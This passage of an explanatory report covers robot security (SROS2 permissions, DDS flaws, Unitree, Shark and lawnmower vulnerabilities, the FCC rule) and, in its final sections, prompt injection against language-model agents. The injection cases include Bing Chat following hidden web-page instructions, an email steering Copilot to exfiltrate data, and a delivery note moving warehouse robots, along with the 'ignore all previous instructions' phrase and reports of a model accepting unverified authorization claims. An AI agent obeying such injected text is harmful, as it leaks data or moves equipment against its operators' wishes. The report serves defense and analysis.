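Each robot uses the authority's certificate to check the other robot's certificate, and uses that certificate to check the other robot's signature. As in DNP3, the fresh random numbers prevent replays. The robots then derive keys from the shared secret to encrypt their messages and compute message authentication codes. Kim and colleagues checked this handshake with an automated protocol verifier, which found no problems.

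In 2018, DDS Security offered only two methods for agreeing on a shared secret. One uses the elliptic curve P-256, which the NSA's December 2026 warning put in doubt, so a fleet that relies on it may have to replace it.

### Reading a position without giving orders

Suppose robot 1 needs to know where robot 2 is so that it can give way in the aisles, but only the fleet manager may tell robot 2 where to go. The supervisor could approve these permissions:

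| Enclave | May publish | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet manager | robot 1 movement, robot 2 movement | robot 1 position, robot 2 position |
| Robot 1 | robot 1 position | robot 1 movement, robot 2 position |
| Robot 2 | robot 2 position | robot 2 movement, robot 1 position |

After the handshake, robot 1 asks to subscribe to "robot 2 position". Robot 2 finds that topic in robot 1's signed permissions and sends robot 1 the key, which lets it read each new position.

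If a program on robot 1 tries to publish on "robot 2 movement", robot 1's DDS software should block the attempt. Even if an intruder has altered that software, robot 2 ignores the messages because robot 1's file doesn't contain that permission. As in the ROS 1 version, editing the file would invalidate the authority's signature.

As with the drones that share a fleet key, permission to read robot 2's position reports could in principle let robot 1 send forged ones to the fleet manager, using the same key it reads with. Kim and colleagues mention that DDS Security can prevent this by adding a separate authentication code for each reader. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) prints sample governance settings that do not enable these codes.

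The permissions apply only to whole topics, so Robot 2 will accept any destination from the fleet manager, including a bay where someone is working. The order also includes no proof of whom the fleet manager is acting for. Other software has to check both.

### Off by default

ROS 2 leaves all of these protections off by default. Fazzari gives little reason for this beyond saying that the main switch is there "for easy experimentation", which fits ROS's origins in research. If security were on by default, a newcomer would have to set up a certificate authority before two programs could exchange a message.

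Another setting controls what happens when security is on but a program can't find its enclave. By default, in permissive mode, the program starts without security, while strict mode prevents it from starting. If a technician mistypes the name of robot 2's enclave, strict mode keeps the robot out of service until someone corrects the name. In permissive mode the robot starts, but the fleet manager can't reach it because secured programs don't communicate with unsecured ones. Any unsecured program on the network can still send it movement commands, so a working warehouse should use strict mode.

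An early objection to SROS2 was that it slowed ROS 2 down. Kim and colleagues connected two computers, first by cable and then by Wi-Fi, and measured ROS 2 without security, with SROS2 and with a VPN. SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some tests, particularly for large messages, and cut throughput by almost half. The VPN reduced performance much less. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from the first full release of ROS 2, running in virtual machines. A VPN also provides less protection than SROS2, because it does not stop one robot inside the network from commanding another.

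Setting up permissions also takes work. Like its predecessor, SROS2 can draft them from a running robot, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that it captures only a single instant and easily misses brief events, such as a single service request from one program to another. Developers therefore have to run the robot with the draft rules, see what fails, add the missing permissions and try again. In 2022 SROS2 also had no tool for delivering the files to the robots, and its developers listed certificate renewal among its limitations.

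No one appears to have published a measurement of how many ROS 2 robots run with security on. The nearest evidence is a survey of the ROS community, cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, in which 73% of participants thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots and only 26% said their organisations had invested at all. This suggests SROS2 use is low, but an organisation can spend money on robot security without using SROS2, or turn SROS2 on without a budget for it.

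### Flaws in DDS itself

Permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. In 2021 Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues tested six DDS products in *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol*. They mainly used fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed data to see what makes it fail. The flaws they found received 13 CVE entries.

Nine of the entries describe individual products that did not properly check the size or structure of incoming messages or configuration files. A malformed message could crash a program and in some cases might let an intruder run code on the machine. Such flaws can undermine authentication, because software has to start reading a message before it can tell who sent it.

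The other four entries describe a weakness in the standard as it appears in four products. A program that joins a DDS network gives an address for replies, and the standard does not require other programs to verify it. Someone could give another machine's address and flood it with replies, which might block genuine commands. In the tests, the replies were 2 to 33 times the traffic that triggered them. Maggi and colleagues write that DDS Security does not protect this information. However, CISA's *Multiple Data Distribution Service (DDS) Implementations (Update A)* (2021) says that one vendor can help customers use its secure edition against the problem.

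The study lists two flaws in the product GurumDDS as unpatched, although Trend Micro, the security company that led the study, announced that vendors had patched or mitigated everything. CISA reported that GurumDDS's maker did not respond. The weakness in discovery has only partial fixes, because a full fix would require changing the standard. CISA knew of no public attack code for any of the flaws.

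Maggi and colleagues also scanned the public internet and received replies from 643 machines running DDS. That is several times the number of ROS 1 masters in the Brown University scans, but DDS also runs in air traffic control, power plants and medical scanners, so the figure is not a count of robots. The researchers did not probe the machines further because that might have disturbed physical equipment.

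### Permissions that outlast their withdrawal

A robot that belongs to the fleet can also turn hostile. Deng, Xu and colleagues studied this case in their 2022 paper *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*. They assumed that the owner had configured SROS2 correctly and that nobody could break its encryption. They identified 23 key functions in the ROS 2 code and built a formal model of how robots communicate. They then looked for violations of six security requirements using a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach.

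The main finding was that a robot can keep permissions its owner has withdrawn. Suppose that in the morning the supervisor sends robot 1 a permissions file that lets it operate the gate of bay 4, then at noon sends a new file without that right. The morning's file still has a valid signature, and SROS2 neither revokes it nor checks that it is current, so a hostile robot 1 can continue to use it. New permissions also take effect only when a program restarts its connection, so robot 1 could keep its old access by not restarting the connection.

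Two further flaws leaked information. SROS2's default settings signed some traffic without encrypting it, revealing which robots were communicating. The permissions files in official example projects also described other programs' access, which any robot holding one of those files could read.

Deng and colleagues tested the effects of robots keeping old permissions, both in simulation and on three small physical robots. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept access to the doors of areas it had already cleaned and closed them on other robots. In the physical tests, a robot with old permissions sent the control station false positions for a second robot. The station then planned wrong routes, and the second robot crashed into walls and other robots. When its obstacle avoidance was switched on, the second robot stopped instead of crashing, but the attack still disrupted its operation.

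According to the paper's abstract, the latest version of SROS2 included the suggested mitigation. The body describes a much smaller change. The ROS 2 project had added instructions for revoking certificates by hand, but no automatic solution existed yet. Developers had written patches for the unencrypted traffic, but the main version of ROS 2 had not adopted them.

Short-lived permissions, which work well for macaroons, are awkward here. If robot 1's permissions lasted an hour, it would have to restart its connections every hour to load new ones. Deng and colleagues instead proposed that the other machines enforce a withdrawal. Each sender would encrypt a message for the robots allowed to read it, and each receiver would check the sender's key against a list from the owner. After the supervisor removes robot 1 from the gate's list, robot 1 can't use its old files to open the gate. This stopped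 the attacks in their tests, but the gate still has to receive the new list, and if it is offline at noon, it will go on accepting robot 1's commands.

Replacing DDS would not remove the problem. ROS 2 can now also run on Zenoh, a newer messaging protocol with its own encryption and access-control settings. A robot that uses Zenoh avoids the bugs in particular DDS products, but Deng and colleagues argued that the flaws they found come from the design of SROS2 and would remain under another protocol. An owner who moves to Zenoh still needs a way to revoke a robot's permissions without its cooperation.

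### Copied enclaves, shared topics and bridges

Many robots run software from several developers, any of whom may be hostile or careless. Xia, Gao and Shi's *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, presented at the ICRA robotics conference in 2025, found that 45 of 54 open-source ROS 2 projects used packages from outside developers. It also tested in simulation what such a package could do.

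SROS2 does not firmly tie an enclave to the program it was made for. It checks the program's name, but a program can choose its own. Anyone who copies the fleet manager's enclave can therefore act as the fleet manager. A restricted program can also start a new one that does not inherit its restrictions. Xia and colleagues suggested tying each enclave to one specific program. Keeping the private key in a chip that never releases it would also stop an intruder from copying the key to another robot, though hostile software on the same robot might still use it.

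Under SROS2, a subscriber also cannot identify which of several authorised publishers sent a message. Xia and colleagues tested this with Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars in which several packages share a topic for the car's position. A package with permission to publish on that topic sent false positions. The other packages could not distinguish these messages from those of the real positioning software, and the car's estimate of its location drifted from its true location. In the warehouse, robot 2 would have the same difficulty if both the supervisor and the fleet manager published on "robot 2 movement". The designer could avoid this by giving each of them a separate topic.

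The bridge between ROS 1 and ROS 2 copies messages between topics of the same name so that old and new software can work together. It is a confused deputy because it has a valid enclave on the ROS 2 side but accepts messages from anyone on the ROS 1 side. In a test, a program that SROS2 had barred from a camera's topics used the ROS 1 side to turn the camera's picture upside down and read its images.

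Xia and colleagues reported the problems to the ROS 2 team, whose management committee acknowledged and discussed them, but the researchers describe no resulting fix. Until there is one, an owner who needs the bridge should treat every topic it carries as open to anyone on the ROS 1 network.

### Listed flaws without evidence

Some reported flaws in ROS 2 have much weaker support. In April 2024 the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published an entry saying that attackers could exploit the access controls of ROS 2 Humble, a widely used release, to run their own code, gain extra privileges and read sensitive information. The entry, *CVE-2024-29450* (2024), notes that several third parties dispute it because they saw no reasonable evidence of a vulnerability. VulDB's *ROS2 Humble Hawksbill access control* (2024), from a separate database of flaws, marks the reported flaw as a false positive.

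*CVE-2024-29440*, published by Freexian, a company that maintains Linux security updates, calls one related entry a "bogus report" that lacks all details. Another entry claimed that ROS 2 sends messages unencrypted. The body that issued its CVE number withdrew it in May 2024, according to the change log of NVD's *CVE-2024-29445* (2024).

As claimed, ROS 2 sends messages unencrypted by default, which its documentation confirms. Whether an insecure default counts as a vulnerability seems to depend on who handles the report. The PX4 drone software received a critical CVE entry in 2026 for leaving message signing off by default, much the same choice. The number of CVE entries is therefore a poor measure of ROS 2's security.

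### Genuine messages with false contents

SROS2 protects a message only after a program hands it over for sending. In September 2026, Shen, Geng and colleagues showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* that hostile code could alter a robot's commands and sensor reports before SROS2 signed and encrypted them. They assumed that the robot's owner had installed a software package with the code hidden in it. The code ran with ordinary privileges, stole no keys and did not change the official ROS 2 software.

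The team ran a pick-and-place task on a physical robot arm 100 times with SROS2 and 100 times without it. In every run, the arm carried out unauthorised movements while the operator's screen showed it performing the assigned task. The sensor reports came from the right robot, had valid protection and were not altered in transit, but they described movements the arm had not made.

Shen and colleagues also tried four ways of detecting the false reports from the data alone, such as checking whether the reported speeds matched the changes in position. The false data passed these checks in 87% to 100% of attempts. The team had built the checks itself and they were fairly simple, so a better detector might catch more, but a detector that uses only the robot's own reports has no independent data to compare them with.

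The attack requires getting hostile code onto the robot, which is a large but plausible step. Shen and colleagues examined 4,429 ROS container images, which are ready-made software packages. Images from outside the main verified publishers accounted for 7.6 million downloads, about a tenth of the total. The team did not claim that any of these were malicious. The ROS 2 management committee also acknowledged and discussed this report.

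The paper proposes signing each measurement inside the sensor, using a secure chip and a counter that only goes up. Hostile software on the robot then couldn't invent a reading or resend an old one without being detected. In the warehouse, the fleet manager would learn where robot 2's wheels had actually taken it. But robot 2 would still carry out the altered commands, so the signed readings would reveal the wrong movement only after it had begun. The scanner in bay 4 is a simpler cross-check, because it can detect whether robot 2 has arrived without relying on the robot's own reports.

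## Weak authentication and excess permissions in commercial robots, 2025 and 2026

ROS 2 leaves DDS Security off by default, and at least one commercial robot, the four-legged Go2 from the Chinese company Unitree, reached customers without those protections. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27509*, several versions of the Go2's firmware had no DDS authentication or authorization on a topic that accepts new programs. Anyone on the same network could therefore give the robot a program that would later run with full control of its computer.

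Researchers published many such flaws in 2025 and 2026, but the missing check differed between robots. Some robots did not authenticate senders at all. In one fleet of lawnmowers, every machine logged in with the same password. Some vacuum cleaners had their own valid credentials, but nothing limited which other machines those credentials could command.

### Robots that obeyed anyone nearby

A new robot doesn't have its owner's Wi-Fi password, so the owner often sends it from a phone over Bluetooth. This connection is hard to protect because the robot has to accept data from a phone it has never connected to before. On 20 September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the setup connection of four Unitree models, two four-legged and two humanoid. The flaw gave an attacker complete control, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. NIST's vulnerability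 database classes one of the 2025 Unitree flaws as a hard-coded cryptographic key, which is built into the software and therefore shared by every robot that runs it. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, as Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more flaws, in the G1 EDU humanoid. In the first, a bridge passed messages from the local network to the robot's internal DDS topics without authenticating the sender, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76639*. The second was again in the Bluetooth setup. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the robot accepted the first setup message from any device but required a secret key for later steps. Unitree's cloud service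 authenticated the customer but did not check authorization, so it would send a robot's key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, whether or not that account owned the robot.

The researchers who found the 2025 flaw said that an infected robot could take over others within Bluetooth range, "creating a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". Laflamme made a similar claim in 2026 and tested it on two G1 robots in one room. The test showed that one robot can pass the attack to another, but not how far it would spread. An outbreak would need vulnerable robots close together, or robots that travel between sites.

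Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, which stopped the attack sequence he had tested. The check does not stop someone who already holds a robot's key. Modern Robotics reports that firmware released on 1 September should block the whole attack, though Laflamme had not tested it. He praised Unitree's quick response and received $6,700 in rewards.

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, the four-legged military robot with an emergency stop that strangers could trigger, still has no reported fix. Spain's advisory lists three flaws, all rated high-severity. The robot lacked a login, a modified control app could join an operator's session unnoticed, and an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. An operator who loses the connection presumably loses the remote stop as well.

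Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that two consumer products accepted commands from any Bluetooth device in range: the Hypershell X, a powered frame that helps its wearer walk, and the HOBOT S7 Pro, a robot that clings to windows by suction and cleans them. The HOBOT's integrity check was also a single byte computed without a key, and the robot carried out identical commands repeatedly, so it had the same three gaps as Modbus. The researchers warn that a stranger might be able to switch off the suction while the robot is on a window.

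The researchers tried to contact both makers before publishing. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The paper reports no fix for either product.

### One password for a fleet of lawnmowers

The same study examined the Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower that runs ROS 2 and connects to its maker's MQTT broker over the internet. A debugging service on the mower required no login and gave the researchers full control of its computer. There they found the mower's username and password for the broker, which were the same on every Hookii mower.

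The broker still had its default administrator password. The researchers used it to list 267 connected mowers and confirm that they could publish commands to any of them. This is the number of mowers within reach at the time, and does not mean that anyone hijacked them.

Each mower sent its position every 30 seconds without encryption, and someone else may already have been reading this traffic. An outside computer had been connected to the broker for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not establish whose computer it was, so it could have belonged to a contractor or an intruder.

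As with the drones that share a MAVLink key, the broker could verify only that the sender had the fleet's password. To fix this, Hookii would have to give each mower its own credentials, and the study does not report that it has done so.

### What the broker should have refused

Once machines have separate credentials, a broker can limit each one to its own topics. For a fleet of vacuum cleaners, the permissions could be very short:

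| Who connects | May publish on | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum 1 | vacuum 1 status | vacuum 1 commands |
| Vacuum 2 | vacuum 2 status | vacuum 2 commands |
| Maker's server | commands for every vacuum | status of every vacuum |

A single rule can restrict each vacuum to the topics that contain its own number, which the broker reads from the vacuum's certificate. The maker doesn't need to write a separate rule for each machine.

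If someone copies the certificate from vacuum 1 and uses it to send a command to vacuum 2, the broker accepts the connection because the certificate is genuine. It then discards the message because vacuum 1 isn't allowed to publish on "vacuum 2 commands". The intruder can read vacuum 1's commands and send false reports about it, but can't control anyone else's machine.

Each Shark robot vacuum had its own certificate, but a researcher known as tokay0 found that anyone holding one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud service. He bought two vacuums and used the first one's certificate to control the second. On models with the necessary hardware, an intruder could also see through the camera and obtain the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

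In a day of monitoring one region, tokay0 counted over 1.5 million serial numbers of Shark machines. About 674,000 of these machines responded in a way that suggested they had the command feature. Many may have been vulnerable, but he took over only his own second vacuum. The count covers only one region on one day, so it does not give the number of vulnerable vacuums worldwide. He could see other customers' machines, which suggests that the permissions for reading messages were also too broad.

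According to *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026), the researcher reported the flaw in March 2026, and it was still open on 17 July. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed it three days later and said it had "completely addressed" the problem. The company made the change in its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

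In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal gained access to about 7,000 Romo vacuum cleaners made by the drone company DJI. Here too, genuine credentials worked on machines they should not have reached. Fortune (2026) relates the case to least-privilege access, the practice of giving each user or machine only the rights it needs, and notes that this is difficult for AI systems that draw on data from many places. Limiting access is much easier for a vacuum cleaner because it never needs to command another one.

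Even with topic permissions, the maker's server needs its own checks. The server is allowed to command every vacuum, so when a customer asks it to start one, it has to confirm that the customer owns that vacuum. Without that check, the server becomes a confused deputy. Unitree's cloud service had this problem, because it was allowed to handle every robot's key and gave keys to customers who had no right to them.

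### A database of robot flaws

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026. It collects published flaws in robots, in drones and in the AI software that they use. Modern Robotics gives the results of its first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
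| *Robot-specific flaws only:* | | |
| An attacker could use the flaw over a network, with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| There is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| The flaw could have serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 assessed flaws required physical access to the hardware. The remaining 229 probably required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine, a common category in such ratings.

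The 79.1% figure is less informative about robots than it seems, because at least 879 of the assessed records are not specific to them. It also covers only flaws that people have looked for and published. Researchers can test a Bluetooth or cloud connection without taking a robot apart, and they choose robots they can afford to buy. A few people account for many of the findings. Laflamme, for example, also co-authored the lawnmower study.

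Databases that rely on CVE entries may miss some known flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request CVE numbers for any of the 38 flaws in their study because they thought the CVE system did little to get products repaired.

Fixes were confirmed for 90% of the flaws in AI software, compared with 49.8% of those in robots. Part of this gap may exist because fixes to AI software are easier to see. Many AI software projects publish their code, whereas a robot maker can change its cloud service without announcing it. But the Vision 60 and Hypershell cases suggest that much of the gap is real. The safety figure is the group's own judgement about possible effects and doesn't count injuries or attacks. VicOne, the security company that helped build the database, sells products for finding flaws in robots, so it benefits if robots look insecure.

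### Whether AI has removed the expertise barrier

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found their 38 flaws with CAI, an AI agent for security testing. They argue that obscurity once protected robots, because attackers needed to know about ROS, firmware and motors, but that AI now gives anyone this knowledge. Lucas Apa, who contributed to the new study and co-wrote the 2017 survey of nearly 50 robot flaws, wrote in a post for IOActive (2026) that this barrier "no longer exists".

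CAI received only each product's name and access to the robot. Testing took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. This is a useful saving of time, but it hardly supports the paper's claim that such findings previously required months of specialized research. An outside human team also examined the Hypershell and got similar results in about five hours. The researchers acknowledge that their times are approximate and do not come from a controlled comparison.

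The study also can't show what a beginner could do, because security specialists guided CAI throughout and intervened when tests reached the makers' cloud services. Most of these specialists work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI. Testing the claim directly would require giving the same robots to people without security training, some with the AI tool and some without. The robots were also easy targets, since finding a default administrator password takes little knowledge of robotics, with or without AI.

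There is stronger evidence from ordinary software that AI can find such flaws with little guidance. On 2 December 2026, according to Modern Robotics, Anthropic showed its Claude models finding logic bugs, in which a program does the wrong thing without crashing. A cloud service that doesn't check who owns a robot has this kind of bug. Given only a project's code and no hints, Claude found 11 of 21 known bugs. It also found new ones, including a flaw in macOS that gave any local user full control of the computer. Robot makers' code and firmware are often harder to obtain than open-source code, but AI has reduced the skill needed to find a missing check.

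Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend that makers use the same tools before a robot goes on sale, but finding flaws faster won't help customers if makers refuse to fix them.

### The US restrictions of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. The category covers mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines. It also includes robot vacuums and lawnmowers, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

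The rule applies to robots made in any foreign country, though news reports often present it as a ban on Chinese robots. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes China as the widely understood target. The rule covers only new models, so shops may continue to import and sell models the FCC has already authorized, and owners may keep their robots. Federal agencies may still buy foreign robots, and the Department of War can exempt particular devices.

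The government's reasons include some of the cases above. K&L Gates writes that the supporting determination cites remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000, which matches the Romo figure. The determination also cites the 2025 Unitree flaws, according to *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности* (Antipov, 2026).

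The rule is a poorly targeted remedy for missing authentication because it restricts robots based on where they are made rather than whether they authenticate commands. A US-made robot with no login could still go on sale. A redesigned foreign robot with proper authentication would need an exemption, while an older, less secure model could remain on sale.

The rule makes more sense as protection against the maker. A maker that runs the broker and issues the certificates can send its robots commands that pass every check. The FCC's fact sheet quotes a warning that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" foreign robots. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that researchers found an undisclosed remote-access service in a Unitree product that year. They could not tell whether Unitree had intended it for surveillance or had been careless. Better authentication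 would not answer that question for a buyer, because it can prove only that a command came from the maker, not that the maker should have sent it.

Robots already in use will still need security fixes. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the FCC will allow security updates for authorized devices until 2029. If robots stay in service for ten years or more, as Mayoral-Vilches estimates, many of those now on sale will still be in use when that permission ends, unless the FCC extends it.

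## Whether instructions in ordinary language bring back the confused deputy, 2022 to 2026

Authentication can show that a command came from the right program, but not why the program sent it. If the program is a language-model agent, a stranger may be able to influence its commands by writing text that the agent will read, without logging in to anything. In the warehouse, a supplier did this with a delivery note that caused a robot to move.

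In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, could drop a translation task and follow instructions in the text it was translating. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed calling this "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He noted that developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed.

### One stream of text

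A language model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Software that uses a model therefore has to join everything the model needs into one text. For the scheduling agent, that text might have three parts:

| Part of the text | Who wrote it | What the writer may decide |
|---|---|---|
| General rules for planning moves | The agent's developer | How the agent works |
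| A request to plan today's moves | The supervisor | Which deliveries the robots move |
| A delivery note | The supplier | Nothing |

The model predicts its next token from all three parts together. The software can label each part with its source, but the labels are tokens too. Nothing in the model's design forces it to give the supervisor's sentences more authority than the supplier's.

In the first examples, people attacked a chatbot they were using themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described an indirect form, in which an attacker leaves text where a model will find it while working for someone else, such as on a web page or in an email. The paper showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat would follow instructions on a web page even when the person viewing the page could not see them. It also warned that a single incoming email might lead an assistant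 that reads a person's email and can send messages to leak data or spread the attack to other people.

### The compiler and the agent side by side

Most elements of the warehouse incident have a counterpart in Hardy's story of the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file:

| Element | Tymshare's compiler | The scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Requester | A user with no right to change the billing file | A supplier with no right to move robots |
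| Designation | The user typed the file's name | The supplier's note mentioned bay 4 |
| Authority used | The compiler's license to write in its own directory | The agent's permission to request moves |
| Check that passed | The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there | The fleet manager confirmed that the agent could request moves |

In both cases one party supplied the authority, another named the object, and the guard checked only the deputy between them. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", and the agent is in a similar position when it reads a supplier's text while working for the supervisor.

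As with the compiler's license, the danger comes from an added permission. A model that only summarizes delivery notes can do little damage if a note misleads it, but the model becomes dangerous once a developer connects it to the robots.

The best practical reason to treat the two as one problem is that the old remedy still helps. If the agent is given a capability for each released delivery and no others, a note cannot cause any other move, however badly it misleads the agent.

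### Steering an agent among its own permissions

The comparison is weakest when it comes to who made the request. Tymshare's user was entitled to use the compiler and to name an output file, but nobody meant the supplier to request anything from the agent, which went and read the note itself.

Capability specialists have argued about a similar case in ordinary software. In *Is this a confused deputy?* (Karp, 2025), a program called Alice asks a service called Bob which of her files to update, and Bob names the wrong one. An agent that consults a web page before acting is in Alice's position. Karp saw the same weakness in Alice's case as in Hardy's story, because one party names a file and another writes to it. Others in the discussion disagreed, and one called Bob a "malicious trustee". Another participant, Mike Stay, pointed out that capabilities would limit which files Bob could name but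 not ensure he named the right one for the task.

A larger difference is that the compiler followed fixed rules, and the user controlled only the name of the output file. With separate capabilities for its two files, the compiler's code would determine which one each write used, and no user could make it swap them. An agent makes such choices each time based on what it has read. Untrusted text can therefore influence which tool the agent uses, on which object and with what contents, even if the agent should have every permission it uses.

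EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email that Copilot would later retrieve while answering a question. The email could lead Copilot to send internal information out of the company without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

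Copilot was entitled to read those documents because the employee was, but nothing checked whether an outsider's text had influenced where the information went. Replacing file names with capabilities would not have added that check, because the outsider did not need to name a file. Restricting where Copilot could send data would have been more useful.

EchoLeak therefore does not meet Karp's definition of a confused deputy, which requires the attacker to designate the object. It fits the broader definition given by Rajani and colleagues, as prompt injection generally does.

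### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after another old flaw, SQL injection. Websites use a language called SQL to query their databases. In SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a form, a poorly written website pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it as a command. A parameterized query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text.

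Willison hoped for a similar interface to language models, with one channel for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields for the two, but instructions in the data field still worked because the fields were separate only in the interface and the model interpreted both. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had no reliable defense. By April 2023 he considered the two-channel solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models.

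David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against comparing the two attacks. It argues that a database treats commands and data differently, so a developer can enforce the separation. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. Developers who expect an equivalent of the parameterized query may therefore trust a partial defense too much.

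David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In his view, developers can remove an ordinary confused deputy flaw but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection. He says they should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and should not use a model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

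The warning about partial defenses is sound, but David C overstates the contrast with ordinary software. Rajani and colleagues' web server example showed that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy problem, even among programs that follow fixed rules.

A perfect boundary between instructions and data would not solve everything either. The supplier's claim that a shipment was urgent, for example, was a statement, not an instruction, so an agent could correctly treat it as data and still move the shipment first. A parameterized query works because a database can store a visitor's text without interpreting it, but the scheduling agent has to interpret delivery notes to do its job.

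Another criticism is that the term "prompt injection" makes an attack with several stages sound like a single flaw. *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection*, the security consultancy Steelwise's summary of a Lawfare essay, treats the injected text as only the first stage. It recommends assuming that this stage will succeed and blocking the later ones, for instance by limiting what an agent can reach. David C reaches a similar practical conclusion and recommends safeguards in ordinary software outside the model.

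### Training models to rank instructions

A model with no built-in boundary may still learn one. In 2024 OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, a method that trains a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and then any text from web pages, files or tools. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, and training reinforces answers that follow the higher-ranked one. According to The Verge's *OpenAI’s latest model will block the ‘ignore all previous instructions’ loophole*, OpenAI first applied the method in GPT-4o Mini, which it released in July 2024.

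In the warehouse, such a model should follow the supervisor's request when the supplier's note contradicts it. Ranking the sources this way resembles an access list, but code enforces an access list by comparing entries exactly, while a trained model only tends to follow the ranking.

Ranking instructions by source is also too coarse for some jobs. Suppose the supervisor tells the agent to follow the handling instructions in suppliers' notes, and a supplier uses one note to ask for a crate to stay upright and for it to go to a different bay. The agent should follow only the first request, though both come from the same source. To separate them, the agent has to work out what the supervisor meant to delegate, and a misleading note can interfere with that judgement.

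### How often attacks succeeded in 2026

OpenAI measures resistance to prompt injection with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the August results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports those for the stronger model that followed in September. In a direct attack, a user tries to override the developer's instructions, while in an indirect attack, the attacker's instructions are in outside content.

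| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |

Indirect attacks became about 18 times less likely to succeed from one model to the next. OpenAI also retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. These results are strong evidence that training can produce a fairly reliable boundary where the design provides none. They also make David C's pessimism about the likelihood of attacks look somewhat dated.

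The figures don't measure the odds of a real breach. OpenAI trained the model against the same automated attacker used in the test, so an attacker with different methods might do better. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt were independent and succeeded at the measured rate, 100 indirect attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 19% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who finds wording that works can reuse it. But many failed attempts may alert the operator, which is why David C recommends logging the model's tool calls.

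Results for Anthropic's models are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside testing company. However, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both can be true, since a model may lead on one benchmark and do worse than its predecessor on another.

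*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next version's system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 tends to accept claims of authorization it can't verify, a relative weakness that matters more for command authority. For example, a note might say that the supervisor has already approved a move. The agent can't tell from the note whether this is true, but a guard that requires a signed statement from the supervisor can check.

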